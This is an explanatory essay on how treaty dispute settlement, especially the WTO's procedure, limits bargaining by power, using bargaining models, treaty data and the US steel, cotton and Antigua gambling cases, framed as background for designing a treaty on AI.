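# How treaty dispute settlement limits bargaining by power, and what an AI treaty would need

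## How a decision procedure changes bargaining between states

Every year, states conclude hundreds of treaties, which are written agreements that bind the states that join them, and they regularly disagree about what they have promised. For example, one government may think a new import tax breaks a treaty, while the government that imposed the tax thinks the treaty doesn't cover it. Within a country, a court would settle such a dispute and the police could enforce its ruling. An international court can hear a case only if the states involved have consented, at the time or in advance, and no police force enforces its judgments. So governments in a dispute mostly bargain, and the one that would lose less if the talks broke down usually gets more.

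Many treaties include a dispute settlement procedure, which sets out who decides a disagreement, in what steps, by when and with what effect. The weakest procedures only require the parties to talk, while the strongest provide for adjudication, in which a third party (a court, a panel or arbitrators) decides the dispute by applying the treaty's rules. Governments have written such procedures into treaties on trade, rivers and chemical weapons, and people drafting treaties to restrict dangerous AI now face the same design problem. None of these procedures is backed by military force. If one restrains a powerful state at all, it does so mainly through what each side expects to happen if talks fail.

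### Power-oriented and rule-oriented diplomacy

The American trade lawyer John Jackson drew the basic contrast in *MTN and the Legal Institutions of International Trade* (1979), a memorandum for the US Senate's finance committee. It concerned the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which governed most world trade before the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced it in 1995. Jackson asked the senators to imagine that country A exports radios to country B and objects to the way B treats the radios.

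Suppose country A wants country B to admit its radios. In power-oriented diplomacy, they negotiate according to what each can do to the other, which includes using foreign aid, military manoeuvres and threats of restrictions on an unrelated product. A small country whose trade depends on a large one will hesitate to complain about it at all. In rule-oriented diplomacy, A and B argue about whether the treaty obliges B to admit the radios. Each predicts how an impartial third party would rule, and they settle on terms close to those predictions. Lawyers call this bargaining in the shadow of the law.

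Both kinds of diplomacy consist mostly of negotiation, and both usually end in a private settlement. They differ in what the negotiators treat as bargaining chips. Jackson insisted that the second kind requires both agreed rules and a belief among the parties that, if they reach an impasse, some mechanism will apply those rules fairly. Without that belief, they fall back on their relative power, softened by whatever goodwill the stronger side has.

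### Why talks break down at all

A breakdown in bargaining usually hurts both sides, so it is a little odd that breakdowns happen. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) examines this puzzle for war, the most costly kind of breakdown. He starts with two players who can agree on how to split $100, though either can choose to fight instead. Fighting costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum, so it is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each. Any split from $31/$69 to $69/$31 leaves both better off than a fight.

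In the general version, the stake is on a scale from 0 to 1. State A wins a war with probability p, and the war costs the two states c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>. A then expects p − c<sub>A</sub> from fighting, and B expects 1 − p − c<sub>B</sub>. Any deal that gives A more than p − c<sub>A</sub> and less than p + c<sub>B</sub> is better than war for both. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. It exists whenever war is costly, provided that the states can divide the stake, neither is risk-seeking, and there is some true probability of victory for them to estimate.

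Fearon finds two convincing explanations for why rational leaders sometimes fail to settle within the range. The first is private information. If both players in the $100 game are certain of victory, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy them both. They could in principle correct the mistake by sharing what they know, but each gains from exaggerating its strength, so neither can trust what the other says. The second is the inability to commit. States may fail to reach a deal that both prefer today because one of them will have a reason to break it later, and nobody can stop it. In Fearon's account of preventive war, a declining state attacks now because a rising state cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength later.

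He thinks a third answer, that some stakes cannot be divided, is weaker because states can add side payments, link one issue to another, or even draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done with construction contracts.

The same logic applies when failed talks lead to trade wars or sanctions instead of war. It also suggests that a hearing that puts both sides' evidence before a third party can narrow the gap between their estimates, but does much less to solve the commitment problem unless breaking the settlement leaves the violator worse off.

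### The bargaining formula

Fearon's model gives a range of possible deals and leaves open which one the parties choose. A further assumption picks one out. Let two sides divide 100 units. Call what each expects to get without a settlement its breakdown payoff, d<sub>A</sub> for A and d<sub>B</sub> for B. (Bargaining theorists call the pair the disagreement point.) Settling saves 100 − d<sub>A</sub> − d<sub>B</sub>, which a breakdown would waste. If the two share that saving equally, each gets its breakdown payoff plus half the saving:

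A's share = d<sub>A</sub> + (100 − d<sub>A</sub> − d<sub>B</sub>)/2 = (100 + d<sub>A</sub> − d<sub>B</sub>)/2

This is a simple case of the bargaining solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. The split depends on the difference between the two breakdown payoffs, so it would stay the same if a breakdown became 5 units worse for both sides.

Suppose states A and B are dividing something worth 100, and A expects 60 if talks break down while B expects 10. In Fearon's terms, the breakdown could be a war that A has a three-in-four chance of winning and in which each side loses 15 by fighting. A settlement saves 30. If they share that equally, A gets 75 and B gets 25.

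Now give the treaty a tribunal that either side can call on. Both expect it to award 50/50, and a case costs each side 4. B would accept the award. A obeys it with probability q; if A disobeys, the two are back at 60 and 10, with the legal costs already spent. The new breakdown payoffs are:

- for A: 50q + 60(1 − q) − 4 = 56 − 10q
- for B: 50q + 10(1 − q) − 4 = 6 + 40q

Put into the formula, these give A a share of 75 − 25q.

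| Chance that A obeys (q) | A's breakdown payoff | B's breakdown payoff | Settlement (A/B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 | 6 | 75/25 |
| 0.25 | 53.5 | 16 | 68.75/31.25 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 26 | 62.5/37.5 |
| 1 | 46 | 46 | 50/50 |

In none of these rows does anyone actually go to the tribunal. The parties settle every time, and the tribunal moves the terms because both know what would happen if they didn't. It moves them only as far as both expect A to obey. A tribunal with a perfect reputation for fairness and no prospect of obedience leaves the split at 75/25. (This is also why counting a tribunal's judgments is a poor way to measure its influence.)

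Most of the shift comes from B's breakdown payoff, which rises by 40 units when obedience goes from none to certain, while A's falls by 10. The procedure helps the weaker party mainly by giving it a fallback better than giving in.

B also has to be willing to sue. If bargaining breaks down, B gets 10 without the tribunal and 6 + 40q if it sues, so it gains from suing only if q is above 0.1. Below that, its threat to sue isn't credible and the tribunal has no effect on the bargaining. A never gains from suing, so the tribunal matters only if B has the right to start a case without A's permission.

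### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that there is one stake, which the parties can divide and which they value in proportion to its size. It assumes that they know each other's breakdown payoffs and make the same forecasts of the award and of A's obedience. It also assumes that they split the saving equally, regardless of patience or negotiating skill, that they keep the deal they sign, and that disobedience carries no penalty. Finally, it assumes that a breakdown leaves each side with something worth comparing, which may not hold for an AI treaty if a breakdown could be catastrophic for everyone.

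Legal costs cancel out only because they are assumed to be equal. If the case costs A 4 and B 12, perhaps because B is a small state that has to hire foreign lawyers, A gets 54 even when it is certain to obey the ruling.

Shared forecasts of the ruling matter more when both states are certain to obey it, because settling then saves only the 8 units of legal costs. A little optimism on each side is enough to prevent a settlement. If each expects the tribunal to award it 55, each values a lawsuit at 51 after its 4 units of legal costs, and no division of 100 gives both states 51. This is Fearon's private-information problem, but the parties lose 8 units in legal costs instead of the 30 they would have lost in a war.

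The economist Mostafa Beshkar has built a fuller model of arbitration in trade agreements, in which governments can settle before or after a ruling or refuse to comply, and the injured side can retaliate. In the best arrangement he finds, a government that breaks its promise is liable for damages only up to the amount an arbitrator sets, whereas the simple formula treats obedience as all or nothing.

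The formula also leaves out rulings that work without any penalty because they give both sides one obvious outcome to settle on. For trade disputes, at least, this omission may not matter much. *Does WTO Dispute Settlement Enforce or Inform?* (2013), a statistical study of WTO disputes from 1995 to 2006, found strong support for the view that the system works mainly through enforcement, and much less for the view that it works by clarifying the law.

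### Why a strong state might accept a tribunal

On the numbers above, A should refuse the tribunal, since every increase in q leaves it worse off. That changes once A considers more than one dispute. Horn and Mavroidis (2006), in *A Survey of the Literature on the WTO Dispute Settlement System*, point out that a member of a trade agreement can expect to be the complainant in some disputes and the respondent in others. A state that is the stronger party in half its disputes and the weaker in the other half averages 50 under either system, but under rules it may avoid some damaging breakdowns.

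A second reason is that no treaty can cover everything in advance. Negotiators leave gaps, which each government is tempted to read in its own favour. Horn and Mavroidis describe a third party's ruling as a substitute for the part of the negotiation that the parties never finished. They note that a coin flip agreed in advance would also break a tie, though its result would have nothing to do with the merits of the case.

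Neither argument gives a state much reason to accept a decision procedure if it is the stronger party in nearly all its disputes. Jackson offered the Senate a few other reasons. Firms can plan investments when they can predict what governments will do. Junior officials can handle detailed questions without involving ministers. A government can also point to the rules when a domestic industry demands protection that would hurt the wider economy. Whether these benefits are worth giving up as much as 25 units in every dispute will depend on the treaty.

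Mandatory dispute clauses also have a drawback, which Guzman uses in *The Cost of Credibility* to explain why most international agreements lack them. He argues that such a clause makes violations rarer by making them worse for the violator, but also imposes a joint loss on the parties whenever a violation happens anyway. States have to weigh more credible promises against that loss.

### How many treaties have a procedure

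Governments strike this balance differently from treaty to treaty. In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos coded a random sample of 234 economic, environmental, human rights and security agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, the register of the world's treaties. She found that about half have a provision on disputes. Fewer than a third of the environmental agreements have one, compared with about twice that share of the human rights agreements. The provisions range from encouraging friendly negotiations to requiring adjudication.

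*(Re)discovering the continent*, the book's opening chapter, reports that 80 percent of the agreements with formal procedures also explicitly encourage the parties to settle informally, and more than half of these put time limits on the process. This fits Jackson's picture well. The drafters seem to have wanted the parties to negotiate under a deadline, with a judge available if talks failed.

There are two possible explanations for why half of international agreements have no dispute settlement provisions. Perhaps strong states keep them out of the treaties where they would be constrained by them, or perhaps many treaties don't need them. Koremenos (2007), in *If Only Half of International Agreements Have Dispute Resolution Provisions*, argues for the second. Using an earlier, smaller sample, she found provisions more often where the parties faced uncertainty, had an incentive to cheat,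 or were making promises that a later government might want to break. When Mauritius signed an investment treaty with France in 1973, for example, it wanted to reassure foreign investors by binding its future governments.

A related result counts against the first reading. Koremenos (2008), in *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?*, found that almost half of agreements hand some task to another body, most often dispute settlement. Koremenos (2009), in a working paper also titled *The Continent of International Law*, reports that whether a superpower had signed made no difference to how often this happened.

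The evidence is less clear on whether tribunals fill gaps in treaties. If they do, vaguer treaties should provide for arbitration or courts more often. The working paper tests this with two measures of how complete a treaty is. One has a clear correlation in the expected direction (−0.45) and the other has almost none (−0.03), so the finding depends on how one measures completeness.

The sample also includes only agreements that states concluded, so it omits any negotiation that collapsed because a strong state would not accept a tribunal. The figures also describe what drafters wrote, which is a poor guide to whether anyone complies. Judging compliance requires looking at particular procedures.

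### Four questions to ask of any procedure

Four features largely determine how much a decision procedure can change what each state would get if bargaining broke down: who decides, which outcome takes effect unless states vote otherwise, what happens when a state disobeys a decision, and how a state can leave the treaty.

The question of who decides includes who the judges are, whether one party can start a case alone, and whether a party can stall it, for example by refusing to appoint an arbitrator. In the worked example, A would never agree to a case once the dispute had begun, so the other party would need to be able to start one alone. Jackson complained that a "footdragger" had many chances to slow a GATT case, and that the panellists were usually officials who represented their own governments at the GATT, which made real independence difficult.

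The voting default is the outcome that follows when the deciding body does not get the required votes. It matters even in the many international bodies that prefer to act by consensus and seldom vote. Jackson argued that the compromise behind a consensus depends partly on the vote that would follow if the talks failed. Suppose the tribunal's award takes effect only if a council adopts it unanimously, and A sits on the council. A can then block any award it dislikes, and the settlement goes back to 75/25. If the default is reversed, so that the award stands unless every member votes it down, A loses its veto even though the judges and the law stay the same. The WTO made this switch for its own rulings, under a rule known as reverse consensus.

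Strong states watch voting rules closely for this reason. In 1979 the United States had one of more than 80 votes in the GATT, while developing countries had over two-thirds. Jackson thought powerful countries were unlikely to trust such a body with much authority while voting power and real power differed so much. Weighted voting is one remedy, but Koremenos finds it uncommon even in treaties between very unequal states. Unequal rules on monitoring and punishment are common in those treaties, so a strong state's privileges may also appear outside the voting clause.

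In the example, A gets 60 if it disobeys and 50 if it obeys, so a penalty has to reduce A's payoff from disobeying by more than 10 before A would rather obey. Some treaties allow authorised retaliation, a measured withdrawal of treaty benefits from a party that does not comply, but its effect depends on who has to retaliate. Jackson observed that a small country has good reason to doubt that its retaliation would have any concrete effect on a large one. Almost half of the economic and human rights agreements in Koremenos's sample include some kind of formal punishment provision, compared with a much lower share of the environmental and security agreements.

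A state's ability to leave a treaty limits what a decision procedure can do. Horn and Mavroidis stress that a trade agreement has no outside enforcer and so has to be self-enforcing, meaning each member must always find it better to stay than to take a short-run gain and lose the cooperation. A state will leave if a ruling harms it more than the whole treaty benefits it, and a credible threat to leave can win concessions long before that point. The typical agreement in Koremenos's sample has a withdrawal clause, and the clauses differ in how much notice a state must give and how soon it may give it. Fearon argued in later work that the longer states expect to live with an agreement, the more the threat of future punishment holds them to it, but the harder they bargain over its terms before they sign.

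## How the WTO settles a dispute, step by step

### The accused state's veto under the GATT

A GATT member that thought another member had broken the trade rules could ask for a panel, a small group of experts who would hear both sides and write a report. All members, including the accused one, had to agree to set up the panel, and all had to agree to adopt its report before it took effect. The accused member could therefore block a ruling against itself, which *Anatomy of the WTO Impasse* lists among the perceived weaknesses of the old system. When GATT members debated reform in 1988, even the European Economic Community admitted that this veto might seem "illogical", according to *Arrested Norm Development*.

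Even when nobody used the veto, it gave GATT complainants a reason to settle for less or not to complain, because they knew a ruling might never take effect. Losing governments could block reports but let many through, partly because they expected to be complainants themselves one day.

In *The WTO Dispute Settlement System*, the economists Bütler and Hauser (2000) count fewer than 300 complaints in the GATT's 47 years and 185 in the WTO's first five. They write that the higher rate could mean either that injured states trusted the new procedure or that it was failing to deter violations.

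### How reversing the vote removed the veto

The new procedure is in the WTO's 1994 *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, or Dispute Settlement Understanding. All WTO members sit on the Dispute Settlement Body, which makes the formal decisions by consensus, meaning that no member at the meeting formally objects.

Reverse consensus keeps that definition but requires a consensus to reject a panel report instead of a consensus to adopt one. Suppose a panel rules for B and against A. Under the GATT, A could keep the report from taking effect by objecting to its adoption. Under the Understanding, the report stands unless there is a consensus to reject it, and B can prevent that consensus by objecting.

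The losing country used to be able to block a ruling by objecting to its adoption, but now the winner can ensure adoption by objecting to the ruling's rejection. To block a ruling in B's favor, A has to persuade every member present, including B, not to object to rejecting it. If A can offer B enough to agree to that, the two have in effect settled the case.

The rule covers decisions to set up a panel, adopt its report, adopt a report on appeal and authorise retaliation. Most other decisions still need ordinary consensus, including the appointment of appeal judges, which the United States has blocked about a hundred times (Law360, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*).

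Members gave up the veto as part of a bargain. In the 1980s the United States often imposed trade sanctions on its own judgment, under a statute called Section 301, and complained that the GATT was too slow and too easy to block. The Understanding gave it rulings that the loser could not veto. In return, Article 23 forbids members to decide for themselves that another member has broken the rules, or to retaliate without permission. That restriction is under strain. In November 2026 members considered Brazil's request for a panel on US duties that followed two Section 301 investigations, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

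### From complaint to ruling

Nearly every step has a deadline, and most have a rule for what happens if one side stalls.

| Step | Time limit | If one side stalls or objects |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 60 days (20 if urgent) | The complainant can ask for a panel, and can do so early if the other side ignores the request |
| Setting up a panel | The second meeting with the request on the agenda | Only a consensus against the panel stops it |
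| Choosing panellists | 20 days | The WTO's Director-General chooses them if either side asks |
| Panel's work | 6 months as a rule | The report must reach members within 9 months of the panel's creation |
| Appeal | 60 days as a rule, 90 at most | |
| Adoption | 60 days after a panel report, 30 after an appeal report | Only a consensus against the report stops it |
| Time to comply | 15 months as a guideline maximum | An arbitrator sets the period |
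| Compliance review | 90 days | The original panel decides, where possible |
| Authorised retaliation | 30 days after the compliance deadline, or 60 for arbitration on the amount | Only a consensus against retaliation stops it |

Consultations are confidential, and neither side loses legal rights by making an offer. If consultations fail, WTO staff propose three panellists, whom the parties may refuse only for compelling reasons. Citizens of the states in dispute cannot serve unless both sides agree, and a developing country facing a rich one can insist on at least one panellist from a developing country. Horn and Mavroidis add that WTO staff normally draft the reports, although the panellists make the final decisions.

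Before issuing its final report, the panel shows both parties an interim report with its findings. This gives them a last chance to settle in private, without having to guess how the panel will rule. Bütler and Hauser's model predicts that most settlements come before this stage, on terms that lean towards the expected ruling.

Either party could then appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing group of seven judges, three of whom heard each case. They could review the panel's legal conclusions but not its factual findings. In Bütler and Hauser's data, the parties appealed 24 of the first 28 panel reports whose appeal deadline had passed. The benefit of delay explains so many appeals better than concern about legal error does. The respondent keeps its trade barrier during the case and faces no sanctions for it, so even an appeal it expects to lose lets it keep the barrier for several more months.

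### From ruling to retaliation

The losing state must bring its law into line with the treaty, but it can choose how. Panels may suggest a method, which the state is free to ignore. Because a state could easily make a small change and claim that it has complied, the procedure includes a compliance review.

If the deadline passes without compliance, the loser must negotiate over compensation if the winner asks, but compensation is voluntary. After 20 days without a deal, the winner can ask for permission to suspend some of its own obligations to the loser, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. The winner should first try to suspend obligations in the sector where the violation occurred, then in other sectors under the same agreement. It may turn to a different agreement only if neither option is practicable or effective and the circumstances are serious enough. Trade lawyers use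 the term "cross-retaliation" for suspending obligations outside the original sector or agreement.

The retaliation must be "equivalent" to the harm the violation causes. If the loser disputes the amount, arbitrators set it, and neither side can appeal.

The deadlines for these last steps conflict. A compliance review takes 90 days, but the right to have retaliation approved by reverse consensus lasts only 30 days after the compliance deadline. Governments often avoid this conflict by agreeing on the order of steps for their case. The United States and Antigua did so in 2006, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative's case page, *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*.

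Even if everyone keeps to the timetable, a state can break the rules for about two and a half years after the first complaint before it faces retaliation: two months of consultations, a month or so to set up the panel, a year for the panel and appeal, and 15 months to comply. The procedure doesn't require the state to pay for the harm it did in that time.

### Steel: withdrawal under threat

In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed tariffs on imported steel, which he planned to keep until 2005. He called them safeguards, which are temporary barriers that WTO rules allow when a surge of imports seriously injures a domestic industry. The European Union and seven other WTO members complained. The Appellate Body ruled against the United States on 10 November 2003.

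On the ordinary timetable this victory might have been worth very little. Members adopted the ruling on 10 December 2003, according to the European Commission's *United States*, a summary of the case. Fifteen months from then is March 2005, about when the tariffs would have ended anyway. (An arbitrator might well have allowed less time, since a president can lift a tariff quickly.)

But the WTO's safeguard rules contain a separate and faster route to retaliation, which the EU called re-balancing. In June 2002, more than a year before the ruling, the EU had arranged for extra duties on $2,243 million of US exports to start automatically five days after the WTO condemned the tariffs (Scoop, *EU welcomes termination of US steel safeguard*). PBS (2003) reported that Japan and South Korea were considering retaliation too.

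Bush ended the tariffs on 4 December, after 21 months. He said they had achieved their purpose, and his trade representative, Robert Zoellick, denied that the European threat had influenced the decision, according to the Macau Daily Times' *US pulls back from steel trade war*. The denial is hard to believe. Weeks earlier, the United States had sought a compromise that would keep some protection and avoid retaliation, but the EU had refused, according to the American Society of International Law's note *WTO Rules Against US Safeguard Measures on Steel*. Bush also had a political reason to keep the tariffs, since ending them upset his re-election strategy in the steel-producing states, according to The Washington Times (2003).

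Still, the United States had 21 months of unlawful protection and paid no penalty for it.

### Cotton: paying to avoid retaliation

Brazil complained in 2002 that US subsidies were depressing the world price of cotton. In September 2004 a panel largely agreed, finding that some payments to US growers unfairly harmed Brazil and that certain export aid broke the rules outright. The export aid included GSM-102, a US government programme that guarantees loans to foreign buyers of American crops.

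The United States made some changes, including ending a cotton scheme that had paid out nearly $3.9 billion since 1991. Brazil thought these changes inadequate and won again before a compliance panel in 2007 and on appeal in 2008. It had asked to impose $3 billion in retaliation. According to *Status of the WTO Brazil-U.S. Cotton Case* (Schnepf 2014), a report for the US Congress, the arbitrators in August 2009 allowed $147.3 million a year for the payments to growers, plus an amount for GSM-102 that would vary with its use.

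For 2010 the total came to $829.3 million. Brazil drew up a preliminary list of 222 American goods worth $561 million, on which it could charge duties of up to 100 percent (Schnepf 2010, *Brazil's WTO Case Against the U.S. Cotton Program*). It could take the remaining $268.3 million through cross-retaliation, for instance by suspending US patents and copyrights. Brazil had argued for this option because tariffs on American goods would also raise costs for its own manufacturers.

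The duties were due to start on 7 April 2010, but Brazil held off after American and Brazilian officials met on 1 April. Under the terms described in USTR's *U.S., Brazil Agree on Memorandum of Understanding As Part of Path Forward* (2010), the United States would pay about $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazil's cotton sector and adjust GSM-102. It would also move towards recognising the Brazilian state of Santa Catarina as free of foot-and-mouth disease, a concession unrelated to cotton.

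This is close to bargaining in the shadow of the law. The annual payment exactly matched the fixed part of the award. But it was only about 18 percent of the retaliation that Brazil could have imposed that year, and the animal-health concession shows that the parties also traded across issues, as in Jackson's power-oriented diplomacy. The United States also found a way to lower the penalty. The arbitrators' formula gave heavy weight to guaranteed loans made through Brazilian banks, so when the US Department of Agriculture excluded those banks from GSM-102 in 2010, Brazil's right to retaliate shrank, even though total use of the programme had grown since 2008.

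The United States had paid nearly $496 million by October 2013, when it stopped. In the 2014 farm bill, Congress removed cotton from most income support and moved growers to a subsidised insurance scheme. Brazil prepared to ask for another compliance panel, but the two governments settled in October 2014. The United States agreed to pay a final $300 million and accept tighter limits on GSM-102, and Brazil promised not to challenge US cotton support until September 2018.

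The payments total almost $796 million. IATP, a critic of the deal, points out that the United States already owed about $147 million of the last instalment for the year in which it had stopped paying. The settlement, in USTR's *Memorandum of Understanding Related to the Cotton Dispute* (2014), leaves open whether the United States ever complied.

### Gambling: a victory that Antigua could not enforce

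Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state, had about 70,000 people at the time of its WTO case against the United States. Its online gambling industry, which served mostly foreigners, was its second-largest employer after tourism. In 1998, the United States began to prosecute people who ran offshore betting sites, and one of them, Jay Cohen, went to prison. *The Antigua-United States Online Gambling Dispute* (Wohl 2009) recounts how a Texas lawyer who heard about Cohen's case then persuaded Antigua's government that the prosecutions broke a promise the United States had made in the WTO.

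The promise was in the US list of commitments on services, which opened "other recreational services" to foreign firms. The United States said it had never meant to include gambling. The panel had some sympathy, but held that a state's private intentions cannot change the meaning of a treaty.

In April 2005 the Appellate Body also ruled for Antigua, on narrower grounds. It accepted that the American laws were necessary to protect public morals. But US law seemed to let domestic firms take remote bets on horse races, and the United States had not shown that it treated foreign firms the same way.

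The deadline to comply was 3 April 2006. The United States changed none of the laws and reported that it was already in compliance. A compliance panel rejected that claim in March 2007. Two months later, the United States began to withdraw the commitment itself, which WTO rules allow if the state compensates the members affected. It reached deals with the EU, Japan, Canada and Australia, in which it promised to keep other service markets open, but it reached no deal with Antigua.

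Antigua then asked for permission to retaliate by $3.443 billion a year, nearly three times the size of its economy. The United States put the harm at $500,000. The arbitrators set the amount at $21 million (WTO, *United States*, 2007).

Wohl reconstructs the calculation. The arbitrators estimated Antigua's lost gambling revenue in two ways, at $304 million and $196 million a year. They cut these figures to $164 million and $128 million because Antigua had been losing business to competitors. They then kept only the 11 percent that came from horse racing, about $18 million and $14 million, because the United States could have complied by opening that market alone. Finally, they raised the figures to $23 million and $18 million to allow for growth, and rounded the average up to $21 million.

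Antigua argued that using the award to impose ordinary sanctions would badly damage its own economy and barely touch the American one, according to ASIL's *The WTO Gambling Dispute*. The arbitrators instead let it suspend US intellectual property rights, for example by selling American films or software without paying the owners. The Dispute Settlement Body gave formal permission only in January 2013, nearly ten years after the complaint, and Antigua had still not used it by April 2014, according to IP-Watch's *Antigua Questions Efficacy of WTO Dispute System Over IP-Related Case* (2014). Wohl had warned that such a scheme could be difficult and costly to run. Antigua also had reason to avoid a quarrel with the United States, where about a third of its tourists came from.

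The dispute remains open, and the United States was still refusing to pay in August 2026, according to *U.S. refuses to pay tiny Antigua after losing case over internet gaming* (Wilkinson, 2026). Strictly speaking, the award gave Antigua permission to retaliate against U.S. trade by $21 million a year, not a debt to collect. That permission is worth little to a state that cannot easily retaliate.

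### Why the three cases ended differently

| | Steel | Cotton | Gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation requested or threatened | Duties on $2,243 million of exports (EU alone) | $3 billion | $3.443 billion a year |
| Retaliation authorised | None needed | $829.3 million for 2010 | $21 million a year |
| Who could fix the violation | The president | Mostly Congress | Mostly Congress |
| Result | Tariffs lifted after 21 months | Almost $796 million in payments, partial reform | Commitment withdrawn, no settlement with Antigua |

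The United States lost all three cases on the law, but what happened after the rulings differed. Part of the explanation is how much retaliation could hurt the United States if it didn't comply. The EU is a huge market, and its duties were days from taking effect. Brazil was large enough to hurt American exporters, though retaliating would also have hurt some of its own firms. Antigua's threat was small and hard to carry out.

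The other part is how hard it is to comply. Bush could end the steel tariffs with a signature. The cotton subsidies were in a farm bill that Congress rewrites every few years, and paying Brazil let the United States wait for the next one. In the gambling case, Congress would have had to change federal criminal law or oppose the horse-racing industry, and the state that brought the case could do almost nothing if Congress refused.

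The United States' withdrawal of its gambling commitment was a limited form of exit, and its terms also depended on bargaining power. The EU and Japan received something in return for their consent. Although Antigua had won the case, the ruling did little to improve what Antigua would get if negotiations failed.

### Why retaliation stops at the harm done

If retaliation is meant to make states comply, capping it at the harm done looks like a mistake, because a government that gains more from a violation than the other side loses will accept the retaliation and continue the violation. The arbitrators in the gambling case acknowledged that retaliation exists to "induce compliance", but still held that it may not exceed the harm.

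The legal scholars Warren Schwartz and Alan Sykes argued in 2002 that it makes sense to cap retaliation at the harm a violation causes. Suppose a tariff is worth 30 to the government that imposes it, mostly in political support, and does 20 of harm to the exporting state. If the penalty is 20, the government keeps the tariff and comes out 10 ahead. If the penalty is 60, the government drops the tariff, and the two states lose a possible joint gain of 10. The government would drop a tariff worth only 15 under either penalty. A penalty equal to the harm therefore stops the violations that destroy value and permits the rest, much as contract law often lets a firm break a contract if it pays damages.

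The political scientist Peter Rosendorff reached a similar conclusion in 2005 by different reasoning. Governments cannot foresee every pressure they will face at home. If a treaty punished each lapse severely, a government under pressure might leave it, or never sign. If penalties are limited, the government can break a promise for a while, accept the penalty and stay a member. The agreement constrains governments less at any given moment but lasts longer. The steel case fits this well. Bush protected the industry and withdrew the protection when the cost rose, and the United States remained in the WTO.

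Horn and Mavroidis give another reason, which they take from the economist Wilfred Ethier. States that expect to be respondents as well as complainants don't want ruinous penalties, but a state already pursuing a complaint does, so a neutral party has to set the amount. The two requests for about $3 billion tend to support this.

The text of the Understanding is evidence against the view that the cap lets a government break a rule if it accepts the penalty. Under the Understanding, compensation and retaliation are temporary, full compliance is preferred to both, and an unresolved case stays on the agenda. Schwartz and Sykes can answer that drafters who wanted compliance above all else would not have limited the penalty. Practice is mixed, and the EU, for example, failed to carry out a ruling on its ban on hormone-treated beef and faced American retaliatory tariffs instead.

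The penalty is also too small, because retaliation doesn't cover harm done before it begins. If a barrier does 100 units of harm a year for five years and retaliation begins after three, the violator faces 200 units of retaliation for 500 of harm. The injured state doesn't receive even those 200, because a retaliatory tariff mainly harms the other side's exporters, and often the retaliating state's own consumers. Brazil received money only because it could give up its right to retaliate in exchange.

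### Whether a price favours rich states

A rich state can afford to break the rules and a poor one often cannot. The problem is worse when the complainant is also poor, because it may be unable to make the rich state pay. In Antigua's case against the United States, the violation was supposed to cost the United States $21 million, but so far it has cost close to nothing.

Defenders of the cap reply that removing it would make things worse for weak states, which are respondents too. Without a limit, the United States or the EU could answer a small violation with crippling sanctions. Heavier penalties might also drive large states out of the system, leaving small ones to bargain without any rules. These defenders blame the way states collect penalties and would make collection easier, for example through compulsory cash payments.

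The reply is convincing for weak respondents but less so for weak complainants. A right to suspend $3.4 billion of American copyrights and patents each year would have worried Hollywood and the software industry far more than $21 million did, even if Antigua had struggled to use all of it. The cap therefore reduced Antigua's leverage. Economists have modelled letting members outside a dispute join in the retaliation, which could give a small complainant a serious threat without raising the penalty above the harm, but the Understanding leaves retaliation to the states that brought the case.

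## Does power still decide WTO disputes? The statistical evidence

The EU, Brazil and Antigua all won cases against the United States, but how much each gained depended a good deal on how much it could hurt American exporters. Three cases can't show that this is the usual pattern, especially when they became famous for how they ended. Economists and political scientists have looked for it across several hundred disputes. They usually measure power by the size of each economy, or by the share of the respondent's exports that the complainant buys, since a state can only threaten to shut out goods that it imports.

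### Why a high win rate says little about fairness

Complainants almost always win at the WTO. Sattler, Spilker and Bernauer (2010), in *Dispute Settlement as Rule Clarification or Enforcement?*, an early version of the study mentioned above that found more enforcing than informing, count only 10 rulings out of 344 that went the respondent's way. (Their own table has just 265 cases that reached a panel, so the exact rate is doubtful, but on either count it is under 4 percent.)

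WTO panels rule only on the cases that governments choose to bring, so their rulings alone don't show that a small state can expect justice.

Suppose there are 100 illegal trade barriers, each costing an exporting state 20. A complaint costs 4 and, because the judges are fair, has a 90 percent chance of winning whoever brings it. Fifty of the barriers hurt strong exporters, and a respondent that loses to a strong exporter complies 80 percent of the time. The other fifty hurt weak exporters. Large states maintain forty of these and comply only 10 percent of the time when they lose. Small states maintain the other ten and comply two-thirds of the time, because even a weak exporter can hurt them a little.

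A strong exporter expects to gain 0.9 × 0.8 × 20 − 4 = 10.4 from suing. A weak exporter expects to gain 8 from suing a small state and to lose 2.2 from suing a large one, so it sues only small states.

| Exporter and respondent | Barriers | Cases filed | Cases won | Barriers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong exporter, any respondent | 50 | 50 | 45 | 36 |
| Weak exporter, small respondent | 10 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
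| Weak exporter, large respondent | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Strong exporters got rid of 36 of the 50 barriers that hurt them, while weak exporters got rid of 6 of 50. The gap is much smaller in the court's records, where weak and strong states win equally often and respondents obey weak winners in six cases out of nine, not far below the rate for strong winners. This is a selection problem, because the cases that reach the court are those that somebody expected to go well.

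Dispute records also omit cases in which a state is powerful enough to get a trade barrier removed with a phone call from its trade minister. So two countries may have few disputes because one is afraid to sue or because the other has no need to.

### Who brings cases

Rich countries brought most WTO disputes from 1995 to 2006, but they also did most of the trading. Sattler and Bernauer's *Gravitation or discrimination?* charts data that Horn and Mavroidis compiled on disputes in those years. Industrialised countries brought more than 60 percent of them. The least developed countries, the United Nations' category for the poorest states, brought less than 1 percent and were never respondents. Developing countries as a whole filed roughly in line with their share of world goods exports, which was around 30 to 35 percent.

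Horn, Mavroidis and Håkan Nordström had already made this point more formally for the years 1995–98. They built a model that predicts how many complaints each member would file from the value of its trade and the variety of its trading partners, and it fitted the actual pattern fairly well. They tentatively concluded that power did not seem to matter. However, they assumed that governments spread their violations randomly across trading partners.

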